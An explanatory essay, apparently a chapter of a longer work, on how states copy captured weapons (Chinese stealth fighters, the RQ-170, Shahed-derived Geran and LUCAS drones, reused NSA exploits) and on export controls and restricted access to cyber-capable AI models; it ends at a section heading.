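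Farley also thought that they had neglected intellectual property law and the arms trade. The law seems a weak barrier, since China broke its licence agreement with Russia to build the J-11 and still bought 24 newer Russian fighters in 2016. The arms trade is a better objection, because a seller can provide training, tools and advice along with the aircraft, which passes on some of the tacit knowledge that a wreck lacks.

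His other point was that China was ahead of every country except the United States. Gilli and Gilli replied, in the second part of The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology*, that second place may matter little when a loose fastener can reveal a stealth aircraft. They also noted that stealth had spread slowly. A Soviet physicist published the underlying theory in 1962, yet by 2019 no country but the United States had fielded a bomber like the B-2 or, in their view, a fighter like the F-22.

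Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh disputed the article in the journal that had published it, and Gilli and Gilli replied in the same exchange, *Military-Technological Imitation and Rising Powers* (2019). Horowitz had argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how far an armed force must reorganise to use it. The two theories are partly compatible, because a country may struggle first to build a stealth fighter and then to train its air force to use it. They differ more over weapons that depend on commercial technology, where Horowitz expected faster copying and Gilli and Gilli expected complexity to continue to slow copying.

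### China's fighters since 2019

China's newer aircraft are a harder test of the argument than the J-20 was when it was new, but their appearance is poor evidence either way. The J-35, a smaller stealth fighter that China displayed in November 2024, looks much like the F-35 but has two engines instead of one. Designers who want to reflect radar waves away from the same directions will arrive at similar shapes, with or without stolen drawings. In December 2024, two large tailless Chinese aircraft appeared over Chengdu and Shenyang, and they did not closely resemble any American fighter in service.

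Performance is harder to judge because both governments keep the important measurements secret. By 2021 China was fitting Chinese engines to new J-20s, and by 2023 it was apparently flight-testing the more powerful engine it had struggled to develop. Gilli and Gilli had reported that China wanted to replace the J-15, a carrier fighter, but it has since given the plane new engines and the equipment for catapult launches. The specialists they quoted in 2019 doubted that China would narrow the engine gap soon, which now looks too pessimistic. Chinese engines may still wear out faster than American ones, but they no longer stop China from building fighters.

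A simple calculation shows how much an imperfect copy can be worth. A radar signal weakens with the square of the distance on its way out and again on its way back, so detection range varies with the fourth root of how strongly the target reflects. Suppose Boria's radar can detect an ordinary fighter at 300 km. If Arden's stealth fighter reflects a thousandth as much, the radar will detect it at

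300 × (1/1,000)^¼ ≈ 53 km

A flawed copy that reflects ten times as much radar energy as Arden's original would be visible at about 95 km. Its pilot would be at a serious disadvantage against the original but would keep most of the benefit of stealth against ordinary fighters. Gilli and Gilli's remark about second place therefore applies to a war against American stealth fighters, but much less to one against China's other neighbours.

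No J-20 is known to have fought, so the best combat evidence comes from the J-10C, an ordinary Chinese fighter from a family whose first version looked a lot like an Israeli prototype. In May 2025 American officials told Reuters that a Pakistani J-10 had shot down at least two Indian aircraft, including a French-built Rafale. India admitted losing aircraft but did not say how many. A single battle is weak evidence of the fighter's own quality, because the result also depended on the missiles, the radar aircraft supporting the pilots and what each side expected of the other.

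The number of stealth fighters on each side has changed the most. The United States built 187 operational F-22s, while China had around 300 J-20s by public estimates at the end of 2025. The United States and its allies had received more than 1,200 F-35s, but these were spread around the world, and China could concentrate its aircraft near Taiwan.

Gilli and Gilli wrote that rising powers could not catch up cheaply or quickly, and the record up to 2026 supports them on speed. China fielded its first stealth fighter 12 years after the F-22 entered service and took nearly 20 years to build a large fleet, whereas Germany had answered the *Dreadnought* in five years at most. The record does not support the stronger hope that complexity would keep China permanently behind, but Gilli and Gilli never claimed that it would. Their argument left open what a country might do with a great deal of money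 and thirty years.

### What a wreck still tells a defender

The Russians who studied the F-117 wanted to detect stealth aircraft, which is a much smaller task than building one. An engineer can place a panel in a test chamber, aim radio waves at it from different angles, and record which frequencies the coating absorbs poorly. With enough panels, a computer model can predict how strongly the whole aircraft would reflect radar waves in each direction. Air defence crews can then choose better frequencies and place their radars at the angles where the aircraft reflects most.

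The Russians did not have enough panels. One of their engineers told Aviation Week that they hadn't "been able to model the entire" aircraft, according to *Još jedna potvrda da su delovi oborenog F-117 dati Rusima?*, an article on the wreckage from the Serbian aviation site Tango Six. He said that testing against an undamaged F-117 would have been quite different. Partial measurements could still improve a radar, although building a working aircraft would require a complete copy.

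The same is true of smaller weapons. After the fighting in May 2025, India displayed large pieces of a Chinese PL-15 air-to-air missile that Pakistan had fired. If the seeker's electronics had survived, Indian engineers could have learned which frequencies it used and started work on a jammer.

Defenders can sometimes defeat a weapon without having captured one. The Serbian crew that shot down the F-117 had no wreck to study. They used an old long-wavelength radar, against which stealth works less well, and switched on their targeting radar only briefly so that NATO aircraft could not find it. American aircraft had also been flying predictable routes, a weakness that anti-tamper devices do not address.

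## Drones captured and copied in both directions, 2011–2026

Air forces send drones where they would hesitate to risk a pilot, so they lose drones over hostile territory fairly often. On 4 December 2011 Iran announced that it had an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy American reconnaissance drone that had come down in the east of the country. American officials later told reporters that it had been flying for the CIA. On 8 December Iranian television showed the aircraft, apparently almost intact, with banners hiding its underside. President Barack Obama asked for it back, and Iran refused.

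### Hijacking or malfunction

Iranian officials said their electronic warfare specialists had taken control of the drone. That month, an Iranian engineer told the *Christian Science Monitor* that his colleagues had jammed the satellite link to force the drone onto autopilot, then fed it false GPS signals that made it land in Iran as though it were at its base in Afghanistan.

A GPS receiver works out its position from how long signals take to arrive from several satellites. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a transmitter that imitates a satellite and delays its signal by one microsecond makes the satellite seem about 300 metres farther away. An attacker who shifts several signals together can lead the receiver off course. In June 2012 a team under Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas did this to a small civilian helicopter drone.

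However, Humphreys's drone relied on the open civilian signal. American military receivers can use an encrypted signal that an attacker cannot easily imitate, so Iran would have had to jam it and hope that the RQ-170 switched to the civilian one. The false position would also have conflicted with the readings from the RQ-170's motion sensors.

American officials blamed a malfunction and said the operators had lost control. A light flying wing can come down fairly gently even when out of control, which may explain why the aircraft landed in one piece, and the banners may have hidden serious damage. A malfunction requires fewer assumptions than a hijacking, but jamming might have helped to cause one. Neither government has published evidence that would settle the question.

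Iran displayed a full-size copy of the RQ-170 in 2014 and later built smaller versions. In February 2018 an Israeli helicopter shot one down after it flew in from Syria, and Israel said Iran had modelled it on the RQ-170. Iranian engineers can therefore control a tailless aircraft in flight, which is difficult because a computer must constantly correct it. The drone's outline doesn't show whether they also reproduced the radar-absorbing coating, the sensors or the satellite link. The Palestinian news agency Wattan reports that Iran has also made lookalikes of two simpler American drones, the RQ-11 and the ScanEagle, after seizing examples.

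### Where the Shahed-136 came from

Some press reports also trace the Shahed-136, a one-way attack drone that destroys itself on its target, to the captured RQ-170. The Iranian company Shahed Aviation Industries makes both the Shahed-136 and the RQ-170 lookalikes, but the Shahed-136 otherwise has little in common with the RQ-170. The RQ-170 is a large jet with no tail fins that carries sensors and returns to land on a runway. The Shahed-136 is a triangular aircraft 3.5 metres long, with upright fins at its wingtips and a propeller at the back.

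Two older weapons look much more like it. In the 1980s the German company Dornier developed a small delta-winged drone to attack radars, and Israel produced the similar Harpy, which it later exported. Iran may have drawn on either one, but the resemblance is weak evidence that it did, because anyone who wants a cheap drone that fits in a box on a truck is likely to choose a short, wide wing and a rear propeller.

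The engine's origin is much clearer. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*, a study of Russia's development of the drone, identifies the engine as a reverse-engineered copy of the Limbach L550E, a small German piston engine. The best-documented foreign contribution to the Shahed therefore came from a commercial product, which Iran could copy without capturing a stealth aircraft.

### The Geran in Russia

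Yemen's Houthi movement first used Shahed-type drones against Saudi Arabia in 2019, according to CSIS. Russia received its first shipment in mid-August 2022. Ukrainian forces recovered the wreckage of one, painted with the Russian name Geran-2, near Kupiansk on 13 September. Two months later Russian officials travelled to Iran to complete a $1.75 billion deal to build the drone at Alabuga, an industrial zone in Tatarstan. Workers there began by assembling Iranian parts.

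In 2023, a second plant, in Izhevsk, started producing a version that Russia also calls the Garpiya. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service considers it highly likely that the manufacturer reverse-engineered the Iranian drone to save money. If so, Russia started producing a licensed copy and an unlicensed one within about a year of each other, and Iranian drawings and training gave Alabuga only a small lead. CSIS could not establish how far the two plants cooperated, so they may also have helped each other.

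Unlike Tupolev's engineers, who had to reproduce every part of the B-29, the Izhevsk engineers could substitute parts, because a small loss of performance hardly matters in an aircraft that flies once. They replaced the airframe's honeycomb lining with foam, bought either of two Chinese copies of the same German engine, and exchanged an eight-layer circuit board for a simpler four-layer Russian one.

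Ukrainian jamming forced the most frequent changes. The drone finds its way by satellite, and a receiver with several antennas can cancel a jammer. It multiplies the signal from each of its *N* antennas by an adjustable weight, *w*, and adds the results. If *a* describes how the jammer's signal reaches each antenna, the receiver looks for weights that make

*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ = 0

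Each jammer in a new direction adds another equation of this kind. The receiver has to keep one weight fixed, because otherwise it could satisfy every equation by switching all the antennas off. With *N* antennas it can therefore cancel at most *N* − 1 jammers, so four antennas can cancel three and sixteen can cancel fifteen.

The Geran drone had four antennas in 2023 and sixteen, housed in a Chinese module, by March 2025. Jammers could still stop some of the drones despite the extra antennas. A Ukrainian air force official cited by CSIS said in early 2026 that electronic warfare stopped nearly half the Gerans in some night attacks.

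Alabuga's engineers also experimented in combat. In November 2023 one Geran carried a mobile-phone modem in a 3D-printed box taped to its tail, apparently to report its position until it was shot down, so that planners could route later drones around the danger. By June 2025 almost every Geran carried a standard version of the modem. A satellite terminal found on one drone in September 2024 never became regular equipment. A Geran that Ukrainian forces shot down on 15 October 2025 had a satellite receiver marked as installed on 8 October.

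Incremental changes worked less well when Russia fitted a jet engine. The Geran-3 flew at up to 480 km per hour, about twice as fast as before, and the Iranian airframe was not strong enough for hard manoeuvres at that speed. Russia introduced two redesigned airframes in 2026, and in August Ukrainian intelligence reported that Russia had stopped making the Geran-3. By then, one factory in Yelabuga, the town beside the Alabuga zone, was producing as many as 5,500 Gerans a month, according to FlightGlobal's *New low-cost US attack drone offers strike range of over 400nm*.

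### LUCAS, the American version

The United States had no comparable weapon when Russia began firing Shaheds at Ukrainian cities. According to Jacobs, in *US military deploys low-cost "Lucas" drone built from reverse-engineered Iranian tech*, a small Defense Department team took apart a Shahed that Ukraine had recovered. As far as former officials knew, the American military had last reverse-engineered foreign equipment for its own use about 50 years earlier, when it copied a Soviet pontoon bridge. Michael Horowitz, the scholar who had disagreed with Gilli and Gilli about how fast commercial technology would spread, helped lead the project at the Pentagon.

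The Washington Free Beacon's *The US Military's Newest Low-Cost Weapon* cites a *New York Times* report that the work began in 2024. SpektreWorks, an Arizona company, makes the drone, which the military calls the Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System (LUCAS), and also sells a version as a practice target for air defence crews. The Pentagon announced its first LUCAS squadron in December 2025, and American forces first fired the drone in combat in the opening strikes on Iran at the end of February 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded those forces, said of the original drone, "We captured it, pulled the guts out, sent it back to America."

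Getting from a wreck to a drone used in war therefore took about two years, compared with about two decades for China's J-20. But LUCAS is smaller than the Shahed, and its warhead weighs at most 18 kg, compared with 54 kg for the first Iranian drones in Ukraine. A Pentagon fact sheet of March 2026 gives LUCAS's range as 804 km. The Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg gives the Shahed's as 2,400 km, though other estimates are lower. LUCAS has a camera and a satellite link, so an operator can choose a new target during the flight, which was not possible with the original Shahed.

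Some published figures for LUCAS are inconsistent. Jacobs gives a range of 512 miles (824 km), an endurance of six hours and a top speed of 63 miles (101 km) per hour, but a drone at that speed covers only about 610 km in six hours. The speed and endurance match the figures in SpektreWorks's brochure for the practice target, so the combat version probably flies faster or longer.

The fact sheet gives a price between $10,000 and $55,000. Mishra (2026), in *What is LUCAS?*, quotes a military spokesman who put it at about $35,000. A Patriot interceptor costs $4 million to $7 million, and the manufacturer delivers about 600 a year. Firing one at every drone Yelabuga produces in a month would use up more than nine years of deliveries.

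The government owns the LUCAS design and can give it to any manufacturer. It has chosen five, and each is supposed to make about 300 a month. Together they would make about 1,500 a month, less than a third of the Russian factory's output, and would need four months to fill the Marine Corps's early order for around 6,000.

This copy was quick mainly because its makers needed little specialised technology. The airframe is a moulded composite shell, the small engine burns petrol, and the electronics are close to what hobbyists and survey companies use. The drone carries no pilot and does not have to be maintained for thirty years. Gilli and Gilli attribute slow imitation to complexity, which is mostly absent here, so their theory would predict a fast copy. The American team could also accept a shorter range, whereas a stealth fighter that is slightly too visible may be useless against its main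 opponent.

Defence officials credit LUCAS with contributing to an 83 per cent fall in Iranian drone attacks early in the war. Aircraft and missiles were hitting the same launch sites and factories, so this figure cannot show how much LUCAS contributed. LUCAS also faced badly damaged air defences and little GPS jamming. Jack De Santis, an electronic warfare expert who fought in Ukraine, told the *Wall Street Journal* that China would be a harder test.

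CSIS argues that the United States has copied the drone but not Russia's way of improving it. Under American rules, engineers need formal approval to change a weapon already in service, while the two Russian plants can alter a Geran within weeks. Knowing how to make such quick changes is a kind of tacit knowledge held by organisations rather than individuals, and engineers cannot learn it from a wreck. The Pentagon has since relaxed some of its procurement rules, but no enemy has yet forced it to change LUCAS every few months.

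### Unexploded weapons in Iran

The war also left American weapons on Iranian soil, because some munitions fail in any large bombing campaign. If 2% of missiles fail, a country that fires a thousand leaves twenty for its enemy to find. Iran's claims to have found some are therefore plausible in general, but most of the details come from Iranian officers and state media, and few have independent support.

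The largest item is the GBU-57, a bomb weighing about 13.6 tonnes that burrows into rock before it explodes. American bombers dropped fourteen on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. According to the Russian site Topwar, Iran's foreign minister said in February 2026 that two unexploded bombs remained at the sites and made inspections dangerous. That spring, according to Al Jazeera, Iranian television reported that a team had dismantled a GBU-57.

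In October Mohammad Reza Naqdi, an adviser to the commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, said specialists had examined parts of a 14-ton American bomb. Shafaq News' *Iran claims recovery of unexploded US bunker-busters* reports that he did not name the model, but *Eron mutaxassislari AQSHning portlamay qolgan 14 tonnalik bombasini o‘rgandi* (2026), from Uzbekistan's state news agency UZA, says he referred to a GBU-57 and declared the study complete.

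General Dan Caine, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, had told reporters in June 2025 that the bombs dropped on the Fordow enrichment plant exploded as designed. Two failures out of fourteen would be a high rate for such an expensive weapon, although few weapons have to survive so violent an impact. If Iran did remove and dismantle the bombs, that weakened its argument that they made it unsafe to let inspectors in.

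Iran's Revolutionary Guards also said they had sent more than fifteen heavy American missiles from Hormozgan province to research units. On 3 May the semi-official Mehr agency reported that Iran had captured an unexploded Tomahawk cruise missile, according to Asia Business Daily's *Iran Captures and Replicates Unexploded Tomahawk Missiles, Calling Them 'Professors'*. In October the Iranian army said it had shot down an American LUCAS drone over Bandar Abbas, and state television published a photograph of wreckage. DeCamp (2026) reported in *Iranian Army Says It Shot Down US LUCAS Drone* that the United States had not confirmed the loss.

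The evidence is better for Iran's seizure of an underwater drone, the Dive-LD, in early September. Vesti Kavkaza's *IRGC* reports that the Pentagon confirmed it. Iran also displayed an MQM-170, a small propeller aircraft that American forces normally use as a practice target. Such a drone would carry few secrets worth taking. Trevithick (2026), in *Let's Talk About The U.S. Target Drone Iran Claims To Have Recovered*, suggests that American forces may have been using it to provoke Iranian crews into turning on their radars, in order to record the signals.

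An intact LUCAS could also be recovered away from a battlefield. Altman and Rogoway (2026) reported in *Shahed-136 Clone Found By Florida Fisherman* that a fishing boat off Florida hauled in a drone of the same family in September 2026, and that the nearby Eglin Air Force Base admitted it had lost one.

### What Iran and its partners could learn

Iran would gain little from copying the LUCAS airframe, because LUCAS is itself a copy of an Iranian drone. It would be more interested in the satellite link and the software that lets several drones work together, if they survived. Iran would also gain little from copying the GBU-57, because it has no bomber that could carry one. But its engineers could measure the thickness of the bomb's casing and analyse the steel to estimate how much rock it can penetrate, and Iran could then dig its underground sites deeper.

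Iran could learn more from the JASSM-ER, a stealthy cruise missile that the United States used heavily in the campaign. Army Recognition judges a full copy unlikely but thinks that fragments of the airframe and engine could help Iran with its own missiles and air defences. A Tomahawk with working navigation equipment might reveal how the missile navigates when an enemy jams GPS. Defense Mirror's *Iran Could Reverse-engineer Unexploded Tomahawk Missiles, GBU-57 Bombs* notes that Russia allegedly examined unexploded Tomahawks from Syria in 2018, so Russia may already know some of those secrets.

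Ali Balali, an adviser to the commander of the Guards' aerospace force, described a similar aim in Sputnik's *Iran Uses Captured US Weapons as Sample for Own Developments* (2026). He said Iran was using captured weapons as a starting point for different designs that suited it better. This plan is sensible for a country with limited industry, but outsiders cannot check his claim until a new weapon appears.

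Former CIA analysts quoted by Al Jazeera worry more about Russia and China helping Iran with the work. Both have the laboratories that Iran lacks and expect to face the same American missiles. A Russian radar designer could make better use of a piece of stealth coating than an Iranian designer could, as with the F-117 fragments from Serbia.

Iran also has reasons to trade, such as wanting help with satellite navigation. Experts interviewed by The National (2026) suspected that Chinese or Russian systems had already made its drones more accurate. Russia has reportedly made such a trade with Iran before. A security source told Sky News in 2022 that Russia had flown captured British and American anti-tank missiles and a Stinger to Tehran as part of its payment for Shaheds. No public evidence shows that Iran has handed over anything from the 2026 war.

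### Tracing the parts

Investigators use wreckage to find out who supplied the enemy. They photograph every marking on a circuit board, identify each component from its part number, and ask the manufacturer who bought that batch. The manufacturer usually names a distributor, which names its own customer, and so on until a company refuses to answer or has gone out of business. Date codes show the earliest a component could have been sold, so a chip made in 2023 cannot have come from a stockpile bought before the invasion.

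In 2022 Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that documents weapons in war zones, examined several Iranian drones in Ukraine and recorded more than 500 components. Companies based in the United States had made 82 per cent of the components. Ukrainian intelligence removed 52 parts from one Shahed-136, and CNN reported that 40 of them appeared to come from 13 American companies.

Ukraine's military intelligence now publishes a database of components found in Russian weapons. It held more than 5,350 in January 2026, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026). Bondar identified 705 drone components that could support AI: 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors. American companies had made about 57 per cent of the processors, 69 per cent of the memory and 38 per cent of the sensors, while Chinese companies had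 made less than 9 per cent of the total.

These percentages refer to the country where the manufacturer has its headquarters. An American company may have its chips made in Taiwan and sell them through a distributor in Hong Kong, so the figures do not show where Russia bought them. Bondar also counted every processor that could run AI software, including many that were probably used for something simpler. A count of electronics also leaves out engines, batteries and airframes, where China matters much more.

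Governments use the findings to decide whom to sanction and which goods to monitor. The United States and the European Union have sanctioned Mado, the Iranian company that makes the Shahed's engine. Western governments have also drawn up a common list of the 50 types of goods that Russia most needs, based partly on parts recovered from the battlefield, and they ask banks and customs officers to look out for these goods. A manufacturer that learns where its chips ended up can stop supplying the distributor involved.

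The buyers adapt in turn. *How Iran can still build missiles* (Croucher, 2026) uses American court and sanctions records to describe a typical purchase, in which separate companies may order, pay for, ship and receive the goods before an Iranian firm takes delivery. Chips that cost a few dollars and go into washing machines are especially hard to stop, because a smuggler can carry thousands in a suitcase. Prosecutions come late, and it was January 2024 before the United States charged four Chinese nationals over electronics sent to Iran between 2007 and 2020. Iran was still making up to 50 ballistic missiles a month in November 2026, about half its pre-war rate, according to a Western official whom Croucher cites.

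### AI processors and who chooses the target

Ukrainian specialists have found Jetsons, small computers that Nvidia sells for robots and cameras, in a Shahed-136, in a newer Russian attack drone called the V2U, and in a Russian reconnaissance drone. A Jetson can analyse video as it arrives without contacting a data centre, so it keeps working when an enemy jams the radio. It also holds the trained AI model, which a captor may be able to copy.

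A processor alone does not show that a drone was choosing its own targets, but Bondar makes a stronger case for the V2U. Drones intercepted in June and July 2025 had mobile-phone modems, but those recovered in October and November had no means of communication, so nobody could have been steering them. They navigated by comparing the ground with stored terrain and reportedly used YOLOv5, a freely available program that locates objects in an image and scores how likely each is to be, say, a truck. Bondar concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous weapon in combat and has kept using it despite civilian casualties.

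Much of this comes from Ukrainian examinations, and because the drone had no radio, there is some doubt about who made the decision. A commander may have confined it to a small area where he expected only military vehicles, or let it search a whole town, which would be far more dangerous for civilians. Suppose Arden's drone flies over 1,000 vehicles, of which five are military, and its software recognises 90 per cent of military vehicles but mistakes 2 per cent of civilian ones for them. It will pick out about 4.5 military vehicles and 20 civilian ones, so more than four in five of the vehicles it picks out will be civilian.

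Most of the other drones are less autonomous than their makers suggest. The Molniya, a plywood and foam drone that originally cost about $300, has simple image tracking. An operator chooses the target, and if the signal fails, the drone keeps steering towards the same patch of contrast in the image. It cannot distinguish a tank from a tractor. Russia reportedly launched 2,200 of one version of the Molniya in September 2025, compared with about 400 of the more sophisticated Lancet.

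An operator of the Russian Lancet drone has described an AI feature that takes over for the final approach. But when the manufacturer, ZALA, showed a Lancet hitting a fast Ukrainian boat, Ukrainian specialists thought the flight path looked as if a human was steering. Another Russian company, Kronshtadt, has advertised drone swarms since 2021, but Bondar found no sign that anyone has used one.

The Geran, by contrast, has moved toward more human control. The first ones flew to fixed coordinates, so they needed no human after launch but did not select targets themselves. Since the summer of 2025, many have carried cameras through which an operator in Russia can pick a target, and radios that relay signals from drone to drone. American officials say that LUCAS drones can coordinate as a swarm while humans remain involved in decisions, but they have not said publicly which decisions.

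## Cyber weapons reused by their targets, 2010–2026

Iran could study an RQ-170 only because one happened to come down on its territory. A cyber weapon has to run on the target's computers, so every successful attack places the code there. A target that has recorded the network traffic or kept an infected disk may have a complete working copy, and it can duplicate the files at almost no cost.

Most cyber weapons depend on an exploit, a piece of code that takes advantage of a flaw in ordinary software. An exploit is most valuable while it is a "zero-day", meaning the software's maker does not yet know about the flaw. Once the maker issues a repair, called a patch, the exploit stops working on every computer whose owner installs the patch, both for the original attacker and for anyone who has copied the exploit.

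Stuxnet, a program that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, became public in 2010 after it spread to computers elsewhere. Journalists have traced it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has admitted making it. Years later, criminals were still using one of its exploits on unpatched computers.

Axelrod and Iliev's model of when to use such a weapon can be reduced to one condition. Let *P* be the probability that an unused exploit will still work in the next period, *S* the probability that it will still work after its owner has used it, *V* the value of having it, and *w* the weight that the owner gives to the future. The owner should use it now only if the immediate gain is greater than

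*w*(*P* − *S*)*V*

If *V* is 100, *w* and *P* are both 0.9 and *S* is 0.5, the gain must exceed 36. This threshold includes only the loss of the weapon. If the target might also turn a copy against the owner, the owner should wait for a larger gain.

### Two Chinese copies of American tools

The best-documented copies are of tools made by the Equation Group, security companies' name for a team they believe belongs to the NSA. In May 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese group it calls Buckeye had used some of these tools more than a year before they became public. According to the report, *Buckeye*, the group attacked a target in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016 with a variant of DoublePulsar, a program that gives an intruder continuing access to a computer.

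Buckeye's version of DoublePulsar differed from the one that later leaked and was apparently newer. Symantec thought the group had probably rebuilt it from network traffic recorded during an American attack, but could not rule out that Buckeye had stolen it from a poorly protected server or got it from an insider. Buckeye installed DoublePulsar with an exploit that combined two flaws, one that the Equation Group also used and one that Microsoft did not learn about until 2018. The group therefore had engineers who could improve on what they captured.

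The evidence linking the Equation Group to the NSA is strong, because in 2016 The Intercept found a tracking code from an unpublished NSA manual in some of the leaked tools. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Used NSA Tool a Year Before Shadow Brokers Leak* notes that researchers have tied Buckeye to China's Ministry of State Security. The United States charged three alleged members in 2017, but they have not stood trial. The evidence is weakest on how Buckeye got the tools. Symantec's press release, reproduced in Scoop's *Buckeye group used Equation Group tools pre-Shadow Brokers*, states as fact that the group recovered tools used against it, but Symantec's technical report treats this as only one possibility. CERT-EU (2019), which protects the computers of the European Union's institutions, wrote more cautiously that the group "may have used" such a tool.

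The evidence of copying is stronger in a second case. *The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021), a study for the security company Check Point, showed that the Chinese group APT31 had cloned an Equation Group exploit by October 2014. Both versions contained the same meaningless pair of characters. The Chinese version also had instructions for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw it exploited. Those instructions made sense in the American original, which shared code with another exploit that did work on Windows 2000. Like the Sidewinder part numbers on the K-13, these details had no use in the copy.

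A note that APT31's programmers left in the code described the wrong kind of flaw, so they may not have fully understood what they had copied, but the code still worked. Tupolev's engineers had to find new alloys and recalculate loads before their copy of the B-29 could fly, but a programmer can reuse code without knowing why its author wrote it that way. Tacit knowledge is therefore a much weaker barrier to copying code, at least until the copier wants to change it. APT31, for example, made a mistake when it adapted the code for some older versions of Windows.

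Itkin and Cohen suggest that APT31 captured the files during an American attack on a Chinese target, during an American attack on a third party that APT31 was also watching, or by breaking into the Equation Group's own computers. The American defence company Lockheed Martin eventually caught the exploit and reported it to Microsoft, so APT31 may have been using an American weapon against American targets. Microsoft patched the flaw in March 2017. Schneier (2021), in *Chinese Hackers Stole an NSA Windows Exploit in 2014*, calls APT31 only "probably" affiliated with the Chinese government.

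### The Shadow Brokers leak

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing Equation Group tools and offered to sell the rest. On 14 April 2017 it released the most damaging batch, which included DoublePulsar and an exploit called EternalBlue. Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were or how they got the files. Schneier thinks they were probably affiliated with the Russian government, but the public evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence against APT31.

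Microsoft had patched the flaw behind EternalBlue on 14 March, a month before the leak. On 12 May, WannaCry, a program that encrypted files and demanded payment, used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. British hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments. NotPetya followed on 27 June, spreading from Ukrainian accounting software to multinational companies, including the shipping line Maersk. It also demanded payment, but paying did not allow victims to recover their files.

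Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) puts the damage from WannaCry and NotPetya in the billions of dollars each, while Itkin and Cohen say WannaCry cost hundreds of millions. The White House estimated that NotPetya cost more than $10 billion. These estimates depend heavily on how lost business is valued, and none comes from a full count of the victims' losses.

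The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya. American prosecutors later charged a North Korean programmer and six Russian military intelligence officers, and published detailed evidence. No court has tested that evidence, but both attributions are much better supported than any account of who the Shadow Brokers were.

### Exploits that insiders and companies sell

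The best-established recent case is that of Peter Williams, the former head of Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris that develops hacking tools. In October 2025 he pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets and admitted selling at least eight exploit components to a Russian broker that openly advertised the Russian government as a customer. His employer had intended the components only for the United States and selected allies. In February 2026 an American judge sentenced him to more than seven years in prison.

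The following month Google's security researchers said that a set of iPhone exploits called Coruna had passed between several users. They had first seen parts of it in early 2025, when a surveillance company's customer was using them. That summer a suspected Russian espionage group was using Coruna on hacked Ukrainian websites, and by the end of the year criminals were using it on fake Chinese financial sites. Google could not say how it had passed from one user to another. TechCrunch, a technology news site, reported that former L3Harris employees recognised parts of it as Trenchant's work. Williams is therefore a plausible but unproven source. The exploits no longer worked on iPhones with current software.

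### The rule on intrusion software

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the export control group that succeeded CoCom, tried to regulate this trade in December 2013 in response to reports that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments. They defined "intrusion software" as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and then to take or change data or make a program run instructions supplied from outside. The new controls covered the systems used to create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not cover the software itself, so a traveller would not need an export licence to carry an infected phone abroad.

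Security researchers objected that they do much the same work as the spyware companies. To show that a flaw is dangerous, a researcher often writes an exploit for it and sends an explanation to the software's maker, who may be in another country. Under a broad reading of the rule, the researcher would need a licence before sending it, and attackers who already knew about the flaw could keep using it in the meantime. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo because of uncertainty over the rule.

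The US Commerce Department made the dispute worse in May 2015 by proposing that officials normally refuse licences for products with zero-day capabilities. It received more than 260 comments, most of them critical, and never adopted the proposal. In December 2017 Wassenaar members exempted technology exchanged to report flaws or respond to attacks, and narrowed the software control to products that command and control intrusion software. American rules based on the revised text took effect in March 2022, with a broad exception for ordinary security work.

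There is some evidence that the rule has affected the spyware trade. Italy withdrew the spyware company Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016, and in 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of FinFisher with selling surveillance software to Turkey without a licence. But Israel, which follows the lists without being a member, licensed exports of the Pegasus spyware to governments that used it against journalists. Licensing also does not stop a target from copying a weapon used against it, and the lists exempt software already in the public domain.

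### Restricted access to AI models

Companies now face a similar problem with AI models that can find flaws and write exploits for them. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) reports that the American company Anthropic announced such a model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release. Anthropic gave selected defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing. These defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a study by Anthropic (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

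OpenAI, its main American competitor, took a similar approach. It announced in December 2025 that it was preparing a trusted access programme, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*, and expanded the programme in April 2026. It then released GPT-5.5-Cyber only to security professionals, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that OpenAI made the model more permissive in June. Both companies require organisations to register before using their strongest cyber functions, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in an AI newsletter.

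The companies can impose these restrictions because the models run on computers they control. Users send requests and receive answers without getting a copy of the model, so the company can block requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. The target of an attack might capture an exploit that the model wrote, but not the model itself. The companies lose this control if someone steals the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Developers of open-weight models give up this control deliberately, because anyone can download the weights and remove the safeguards.

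Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, argued that restricted access leaves out small security teams and the volunteers who maintain much of the world's free software. The objection is fair because attackers can exploit a flaw in a volunteer's program as easily as one in Microsoft's software. Axios adds that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without the strongest models.

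Restrictions can also send customers elsewhere. In June 2026 the US government blocked foreign access to another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, which led to the model's suspension worldwide. South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* reports that the shutdown created an opening for Chinese competitors.

### How far open-weight models trail

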